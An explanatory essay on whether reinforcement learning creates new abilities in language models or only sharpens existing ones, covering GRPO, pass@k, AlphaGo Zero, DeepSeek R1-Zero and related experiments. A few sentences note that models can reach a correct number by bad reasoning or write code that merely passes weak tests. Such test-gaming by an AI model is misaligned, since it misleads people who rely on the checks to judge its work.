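# Can reinforcement learning give AI models entirely new abilities?

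## What the question means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the early stages of training, the model learns to reproduce text that people or other models have already written. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a grading procedure rewards the good ones. Some researchers think this later stage gives a model abilities it did not have before, while others think it makes the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using "new ability" to mean different things.

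### From imitation to reward

The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model predicts text but is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, gives the example of asking a freshly pretrained model for the capital of France. The model may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions in its training text usually appear next to more quiz questions.

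Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on chosen example answers. As in pretraining, the update raises the probability of each next token in the example. Both stages are therefore imitation learning and differ mainly in the text the model imitates.

Developers first added reinforcement learning to this sequence to fit models to human preferences. Lambert (2026), the executive director of Trillium Labs, traces the recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 in the lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. OpenAI fine-tuned that model on human demonstrations, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then optimised the first model against the second. By 2024 developers had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for example by testing whether a number matches the solution or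 whether code passes its tests. This kind of training was central to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A companion model, R1-Zero, skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The stage has since come to use a great deal of computing power. Lambert shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are projections and may be off.

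The base model is the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion. In some papers it has only been pretrained, and in others it has also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The two kinds can respond quite differently to the same reward, so a claim about "the base model" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the paper used.

### One step of training

The most common RLVR algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A small invented example shows how it works.

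The prompt is: add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 3. The correct answer is 147. The model generates a group of, say, eight rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt from the first token to the last. A program compares each final number with 147 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight are right. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better that rollout did than its group:

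$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, because the reward doesn't show which steps mattered. The update then changes the weights to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single update, and the original algorithm also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts.

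A rising reward is evidence of a new ability only if the scoring method measures that ability. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers instead, which removes one source of error but not all of them. In one run described in *What Broke & Why*, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

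Nobody shows the model a correct solution during this procedure. All the information comes from comparing the model's own attempts. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A group in which every rollout succeeds also contributes nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts fails entirely as $(1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight fails entirely about 92% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53% of the time. At one success in 10,000, even a group of 64 fails entirely more than 99% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups that all fail or all succeed and keeps sampling until every group in the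 batch contains both successes and failures. This saves computation but produces no successes on problems the model always fails.

Training can still change the model when all the rollouts for a prompt get the same score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that an algorithm can score each rollout against a fixed constant instead of the group's mean, so that even such a group produces an update. If all the rollouts failed, the update pushes the model away from those failures but contains no example of success. Updates from other prompts also keep changing the weights. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that some prompts whose rollouts all failed become solvable after small shifts elsewhere in the model's behaviour. So a model can come to solve a problem that gave it no direct training signal at first, but only indirectly.

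### Counting what a model can do in many attempts

If reinforcement learning builds on rare successes, we need to know how rare they are before training begins. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

A model can look hopeless at a problem when given one attempt but fairly capable when given 100. If it has a 1% chance of success per attempt, it fails 100 independent attempts with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested a programming model on problems with unit tests. It shows three problems on which the model's chances of success per attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over 100 attempts, the model is nearly certain to solve the first two at least once and has about a 39% chance of solving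 the third. Across the whole test set, the best version of the model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% within 100.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate, and estimating pass@k takes some care. Making $k$ attempts and checking for a success gives a very noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$ of attempts on each problem (they used 200), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

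$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which they then average over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of $k$ attempts, out of the $n$ made, that would miss every correct one. With 200 attempts and 2 successes, the estimate of pass@100 is about 75%, with 1 success it is 50%, and with none it is 0. These values look crude, but for a model with a true rate of 1% they average out to the right answer, 63%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate $\hat{p}$ and compute $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$. In this example the shortcut averages about 55%, which is too low, and this is the bias that the formula removes.

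The number also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. So a model's reach, meaning the set of problems it solves at least once, is well defined only for stated settings and a stated number of attempts, since a model can fail a problem 100 times and still solve it within 10,000 attempts.

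*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar word "reachability" differently, to mean how far a model could improve with further training. Its example shows why the two ideas need separate names. Two checkpoints of OLMo, an openly released model, both had 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same reinforcement learning their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Accuracy before training did not reveal that difference. Whether pass@k at large $k$ would have done better is a separate question, and researchers dispute how much pass@k proves about ability.

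### Four senses of "novel"

An ability can be new relative to the base model, the training data, human knowledge or the pace of progress. Each comparison requires different evidence, and an ability that is new by one comparison may not be new by the others.

An ability is new relative to the base model if it lets the trained model solve problems that the base model cannot. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned to apply functions $f$ and $g$ separately, without seeing any examples of the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the model the combination. If the base model had failed at the combination in all of, say, 1,000 attempts per problem, the skill would be new to the model, at least when measured with that many attempts. It would not be new to people, who learn in school to apply one rule after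 another.

A base model can also sometimes carry out a procedure that was absent from its training data. Suppose someone invents a new cipher and explains it in the prompt, and a model that has had no reinforcement learning decodes the message correctly once in thirty tries. None of its training text contained that procedure, yet reinforcement learning would only have to make its occasional successes frequent. This kind of novelty is also the hardest to check, because one has to know what was in the data. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by creating a corpus of 9 million short text games and training small models on it from scratch. They could therefore set exactly how often the corpus showed a chosen move, from once in 23 relevant decisions down to once in 23,000. For a model trained on a large part of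 the web, it is nearly impossible to prove that a procedure appears nowhere in the data, and it's not obvious how similar another procedure would have to be to count as an appearance.

Another standard is whether a model produces results new to humanity, which is also easier to meet than it sounds. A model meets it by multiplying two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, using the method taught in arithmetic textbooks. Nobody would call that a discovery, and people usually mean a result that experts wanted and couldn't get. But even a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades wouldn't show that reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability, because the base model might have found the same proof given enough attempts.

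The last comparison is with the trend of progress. Imagine a benchmark on which each year's best model gains ten points, and a model that gains its ten points on schedule by solving problems its own base model never solved in thousands of attempts. Its abilities are new relative to the base model, and progress has not departed from the trend at all. The reverse can happen as well. A cheaper training method might double the yearly gain purely by making models reliable on problems they already solved occasionally, and then the curve would bend without any model going beyond its base model's reach. (Deciding whether a curve has really bent is a statistical problem in its own right.)

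### Eliciting an ability and creating one

The comparison with the base model bears most directly on what reinforcement learning does. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish two possible results of training. Training elicits a capability when it makes a behaviour the base model could already produce in practice more reliable, and creates a capability when it brings a previously out-of-reach behaviour within practical reach. They call the set of behaviours within a model's practical reach its "accessible support".

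Their argument starts from a standard result. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the base model's distribution $p_0$. The ideal solution gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the answer's reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training multiplies the probability that the base model gave to each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. The effect can be enormous. Let correct answers earn 1, wrong answers 0, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The factor for a correct answer is then $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A model that was right once in 10,000 attempts would, at this ideal solution, be right about 69% of the time. On a benchmark that would look like an ability arriving from nowhere, but it is sharpening: probability has moved towards answers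 the base model already gave. Performance alone, then, cannot settle which of the two has happened.

Li and Liu rightly reject the strictest test of a new ability, which is that the base model gave the correct answers a probability of exactly zero. The formula suggests this test because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. But the last operation in a language model, the softmax, gives every possible token a probability above zero, so in general every finite text has some chance of appearing, even the complete proof of an unsolved conjecture. Every improvement would then count as elicitation, and the question would be settled without an experiment. The test would also ignore how small a probability can be. If a solution needs 200 consecutive steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, the solution's probability is $10^{-200}$, which is above zero but so small that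 no computer will ever sample it.

An experiment cannot show that a model's probability of success is exactly zero. As Qu notes in defining "effective" support, finite sampling cannot separate a probability of zero from a very small one. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% will fail 1,000 attempts in a row about one time in twenty. An experimenter can establish only that successes are too rare to find with a given number of samples. The same limit applies to training, because the algorithm can reinforce only the successes it samples.

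Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Some appear under ordinary sampling. Some are rare on a single attempt but turn up among many, and they warn that strengthening these is especially easy to mistake for creating them. Others are behind what they call barriers, where the model must complete a long series of unlikely intermediate steps before it gets any reward. They argue that reaching these takes something that changes how the model produces attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress. The hardest to reach are behaviours for which the base model has no material to build on. On this account, the name of the training method does not determine whether it creates new behaviours. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can add behaviours that the base model would practically never produce, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only elicit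 behaviours the model already has. A fairer test of what reward adds would compare reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model to imitate only its own successful attempts.

Under a practical definition, the boundary depends on the budget, and Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, none of 90 training runs learned the crucial move when the corpus contained it in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer. At the 1-in-232 level, the researchers then gave 20 runs four or eight times the budget, with the same base models, and 15 learned it. Someone who had stopped after the first 90 runs might have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach these models the skill, so any claim that it created a new ability needs to state the number of attempts.

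The formula describes a single reweighting of a fixed base model, but an actual run makes hundreds or thousands of small updates and samples each new batch from the latest version of the model. Even if each update only strengthens answers that the current model already gives, the final model may give answers that the original would practically never have produced. This lends some support to the view that reinforcement learning can create abilities.

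## The hope that reinforcement learning would go beyond human examples

Many small updates might change a model a great deal. The most optimistic views of how much come from researchers who saw reinforcement learning overtake the best human players at board games. They begin their argument with the limits of imitation.

### The limits of imitation

A model trained to reproduce examples does so perfectly when its output has the same distribution as the examples. This objective doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones. If 30% of the worked solutions in the training text contain an arithmetic error, 30% of a perfect imitator's solutions will too.

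The same goes for errors that everybody makes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine training a system on the human reasoning of earlier periods. With the thinking of 5,000 years ago it might explain a physical problem by spirits, with that of 1,000 years ago by God, and with that of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by making hypotheses and running experiments, and a system that only copies what they wrote has no way to do that. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go program described below, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.)

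Imitation also has trouble with long tasks, because small errors compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly this can go. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert it imitates in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters, and the task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then the learner's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

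$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. One factor of $T$ is there because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because a mistake can put it in a situation that none of its examples covered, where it may go wrong on every remaining step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the damage does grow this fast on some problems. Their example, from Kääriäinen, resembles a language model. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output. With an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items and about 284 in a sequence of 1,000. If errors didn't compound, the numbers would be 0.1 and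 1.

This is a worst case, and there are ways to limit compounding errors without using reward. Ross and colleagues propose letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and adding the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the learner's shortfall against the expert then grows only in proportion to $T$. Compounding errors therefore show that a learner needs to practise in the situations its own mistakes create. Reinforcement learning provides this practice automatically, since the model trains on its own rollouts. The method of Ross and colleagues provides it too, but it needs an expert available during training, which is expensive for tasks of thousands of steps, and at best it brings the learner up to the expert's level.

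### An imitator can beat its teachers

An imitator can sometimes do better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to continue the written records of online chess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received no reward and had no access to the board or the rules, but the first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above the strongest players in their data.

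The models outplayed the players in their training data only at a very low temperature. At the ordinary temperature, a model picks each move about as often as those players did, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting such an average of teachers can't beat the best teacher. Near a temperature of zero, the model almost always picks the most common move, in effect taking a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are split among six different blunders. At the ordinary temperature, a model that imitates them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a low temperature it does so nearly every time. In the experiment, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where the right choice mattered a lot.

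The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think its data were too uniform. This makes sense, because lowering the temperature works like a vote, which removes only the errors that players don't share. If 5% of players find the best move and 60% prefer a natural-looking alternative, a model at low temperature will almost always play the alternative. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts.

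The chess model outperformed everyone in its training data through sharpening alone, with no reward, so outperforming the people in the training data doesn't show that a model gained an ability from reinforcement learning. Reward could add a way to favor the move that only 5% of players find. If games with that move end in wins more often, training will make it more common, however rare it was.

### What happened in Go and chess

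The most famous case of this is Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points and try to surround territory. The lecture notes *AlphaGo* describe how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its AlphaGo program. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate the moves in about 160,000 games by strong human players. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time and played like a strong amateur. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and an update after each game made every move by the winner more likely and every move by the loser less likely. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. In real games, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a tree search, which tries out thousands of continuations before choosing a move.

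In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) still uses the move as its leading example of machine knowledge that people lacked. But AlphaGo's training started with human games, and the program searched ahead during play, so the move alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

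AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, is much better evidence. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and its network started with random weights. In each position, the program ran a tree search to rate the possible moves, and DeepMind trained the network to match those ratings and to predict the eventual winner. Because the search looked ahead, its ratings were better than the network's initial ones. Training on them improved the network, which in turn improved the next search. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

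AlphaZero then applied the approach to chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. These programs had learned nothing from people, so their training did more than make them reliable at something people had taught them. Reinforcement learning combined with search can therefore create abilities almost from scratch, at least in board games.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already known to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network had come to represent many human chess concepts, though it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge that people didn't have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it helped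 that version choose the right move in new positions, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for the pattern better than human games did.

They then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the surviving concepts. The players solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

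One puzzle gives an idea of what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could sacrifice its queen a few moves later and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn still on h7. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined the two in a new way.

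The study is small, and it counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may have partly primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Still, world champions failed to find most of these moves without help, and it's hard to see how a program limited to copying human play would have discovered them.

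### From board games to language models

Silver and Sutton think that AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself when it moved from games to language. The game programs had that ability, but they never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models handle a huge range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton argue that they are now limited by human knowledge, because the best human data will soon run out and the training text can't contain a proof that nobody has found. They expect the next generation of systems to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery by learning mainly from "experience", meaning data that a system generates by acting and observing the results.

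They envisage much more than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as developers now practise it. Their systems would learn over months or years instead of in short exchanges, and would act through computers and laboratory instruments as well as conversation. The systems might also come to reason in ways that don't resemble human language. Most importantly, rewards would come from the consequences of the systems' actions. If human raters judge a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, they will mark down a good idea they don't understand, and training will steer the model away from it. For an experiment meant to produce a stronger material, measuring the material's strength avoids this. An earlier paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), had stated the underlying idea in its most general form, as the hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to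 produce the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* contains no experiments. It cites two systems in mathematics as signs that the change had already begun. One is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other is DeepSeek's R1. Silver and Sutton quote a remark from DeepSeek's work on it: "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

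That work included R1-Zero, whose name suggested a comparison with AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, V3-Base. The model received one reward for a correct final answer or working code, and another for marking off its reasoning from its answer. On the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. When DeepSeek took the trained model's most common answer among 64 attempts, accuracy was 86.7%.

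The answers also grew longer, and DeepSeek published one that became famous. Partway through an equation, an intermediate version of the model stopped, flagged an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. Nobody had written demonstrations of this for it to copy, and DeepSeek presented the episode as a sign that reward alone had led the model to rethink its work.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon undermined that interpretation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They sampled answers from V3-Base and found that it already corrected itself in this way before any of this reinforcement learning. This isn't surprising, since pretraining text contains many examples of people noticing their own mistakes. The rise in AIME scores is real, but the behaviour that looked most like a discovery was already in the base model. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which used no human data at all, R1-Zero went without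 demonstrations only in its final stage of training. A model that starts at 15.6% can also improve a great deal through sharpening alone, meaning that it becomes more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. A number of researchers have since explained gains of this kind that way.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

The original AlphaGo resembles today's language models more closely than AlphaGo Zero does. Its network first learned to imitate people and then learned from the outcomes of games. Each move in a game got the same credit, just as GRPO gives each token in a rollout the same advantage. According to the lecture notes, this way of assigning credit is crude but works because the network already plays well.

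A Go program can easily learn without human games because even two players who move at random will produce a winner, so every game contains some information about which moves are better. A language model with random weights would write gibberish and never earn a reward to learn from. Human games turned out to be unnecessary for Go, and perhaps even a hindrance, but nobody has a comparable way to train a language model without human text. This seriously weakens the analogy between Go programs and language models, because the clean evidence that reward creates abilities comes from programs that started without human examples.

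Language models also choose among far more options than Go programs do. A Go position offers around 250 legal moves, so a search with thousands of simulations can try any of them. A typical language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens at each step and may take thousands of steps to answer one question, so it can't try everything even once. In practice the base model narrows the choice to a few plausible tokens, which makes learning possible. But this also means that training seldom explores tokens to which the base model gives a low probability, so it may never try a first step that is unusual but brilliant.

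Self-play also gives Go programs an opponent that is always about as strong as they are, which language models lack. The program wins some games and loses others at every stage, so it always has something to learn from. A set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model. As the model improves, more of the problems become too easy to teach it anything, and some may always stay too hard, so somebody has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty. Silver and Sutton say that any fixed procedure for generating training data will soon fall behind the system it trains.

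In Go, the rules determine who won, and a computer can apply them instantly. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked almost as easily, although a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning or write code that passes a weak set of tests. In *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, Varoquaux (2025) argues that easy checking and rapid trial and error explain why AI became superhuman at games, and why mathematics looked like the next candidate. On this view, the successes in Go and mathematics give little reason to expect the same in other subjects.

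Tree search during training no longer seems essential for getting from random play to very strong play in Go. This matters for language models because AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a tree search that was always a little better than the network itself, while R1-Zero wrote out complete answers and learned which ones were right. If search had been the real source of new knowledge in Go, the precedent would have little bearing on language models trained like R1-Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a Go program trained from random weights with no search during training, and reports a level comparable to AlphaGo's. Training took five months on seven ordinary graphics cards, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate its games. However, the program's reported level is well short of AlphaGo Zero's,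 and its training method learned a separate value for each possible move, which gives finer guidance than one score for a whole answer.

### The hope in 2026 and the problem of repetition

Silver has since acted on his argument by leaving DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to a blog post from March, *Era of Experience* (2026). The company's first funding round was reported at around one billion dollars. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a wider group of researchers who have left leading AI companies because they doubt that larger language models will be enough. Most of their start-ups are working on either reinforcement learning or world models, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning". In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and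 Khurram Javed*, he says that all learning is continual and that the field has become strange.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a different version of the hope, held by the large AI companies. They are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will acquire general skills, such as working on a vague problem for weeks and recovering from mistakes. It could then learn whatever else it needs while doing a job, with no further change to its weights. This approach still starts from human examples and uses short, checkable tasks, both of which Silver and Sutton want to move beyond, so the failure of one bet wouldn't refute the other.

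Patel doubts that checking is enough. He points out that models have improved much more slowly at using ordinary computer programs and websites than at coding, even though it's easy to check whether the right item got ordered. He argues that a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. For a coding task, a thousand copies of the model can each get their own copy of the same software project. But if they all try to practise the same checkout on Amazon, Amazon will detect the bots and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but so far that takes a lot of labour.

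Patel expects this obstacle to fall once models can build the imitation websites themselves. He is more worried about tasks such as starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt takes months or years and changes the conditions for the next one. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small variations to find out which decision won it. Present training methods need such repetition because models learn so little from each attempt. People need far less practice to learn to drive. The Transformer article's writer qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, whereas the system behind Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

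The objection identifies a condition that was easy to overlook because Go met it so readily. Patel's evidence for the objection is less solid. He acknowledges that computer use may lag for other reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks may not carry over to long projects, but admits he may be reading too much into it. How well they carry over is, as he says, an open empirical question. If they carry over very well, a model wouldn't need to practise elections to be good at them.

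Silver and Sutton accept part of the point. They say that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the experience itself, which may slow AI's progress. A new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* goes further, arguing that AI systems would first become extremely good at AI research inside a data centre, then use that skill to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. After that, a few months of messy real-world data would be enough. On this view, today's algorithms do need mass repetition. The argument also depends on AI research being something a system can practise many times and check, which is plausible for small experiments that finish overnight but much less so for training runs that occupy a company's computers for months.

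## The case that reinforcement learning only strengthens existing abilities

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning, as developers now apply it to language models, mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do. They support this view with a mathematical argument about what the training can reinforce, and with experiments that reproduce much of the improvement using a worthless reward or no training at all.

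### What the mathematics allows

Li and Liu's argument began from the ideal result of maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. To derive that result for a single prompt, let $q$ be the distribution over answers after training, and let $p_0$ and $R$ again stand for the base model's distribution and the reward. The objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

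The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and $p_0$. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible $q$ is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{q^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in $p_0$ cancel, leaving

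$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the optimum.

If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99. Training raises those odds to about 222 to 1, a success rate above 99%. The same training raises a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts to a success rate of only about 0.002%.

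However, this limit depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $10^{43}$, and the one-in-a-billion answer also becomes almost certain. Developers can remove the penalty altogether, and Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that doing so gave similar performance. The limit imposed by sampling is harder to remove. The formula assumes that the reward of every possible answer is known, but a real algorithm learns the rewards only of the answers it samples.

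If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem one time in a million, that chance falls to about 0.0016%, and the model would need some 60,000 groups on the same prompt to expect a single success. Real runs make far fewer attempts per problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 17,000 problems for 460 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or roughly 28 attempts per problem over the whole run.

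Both calculations treat each prompt separately. They are inconclusive because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to others. Suppose a model learns, on easy counting problems, to check whether it has counted anything twice. This habit might raise its success rate on a hard problem from one in a million to one in a hundred before it has received any reward there, and from then on it can learn from the hard problem directly. Combining skills from different prompts could have a similar effect, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

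### Choosing among habits from pretraining

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing behaviours, researchers should be able to observe that selection. This is hard with most models because their developers don't disclose the pretraining text. Zhao and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on mathematical documents mixed with collections of worked solutions. Each collection had a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which one an answer resembled. TinyGSM contained short Python programs, another collection contained code in a different style, and a third contained ordinary prose. The base models had no separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though their pretraining data already included many worked examples.

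The researchers then rewarded correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, mostly using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. A model with 150 million weights that had been trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the problems. Its single-attempt accuracy rose fastest during that pass. By the end of training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

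The ideal formula doesn't account for this narrowing. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the ratio of correct programs to correct prose solutions for a given problem should stay the same. The narrowing probably occurs because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If programs are right more often than prose across the training set, they receive more reward, and the model learns a general preference for programs.

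Reinforcement learning didn't always favor the more accurate format. One base model gave 62% of its answers in the second code style and 28% in TinyGSM's, and training moved it to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the second style in pretraining, the base model's mix of answers was similar, but training moved it to the second style and overall accuracy dropped.

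Selecting a format can't be the whole explanation, though. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, with no other format to choose, also improved. Models with 1 billion weights also got better at MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after reinforcement learning only on GSM8K. One that had been pretrained on all three collections went from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500. The calculation for a single prompt leaves out this transfer to other prompts. The gains were largest when the pretraining text contained problems resembling those in MATH-500, so they still depended on pretraining.

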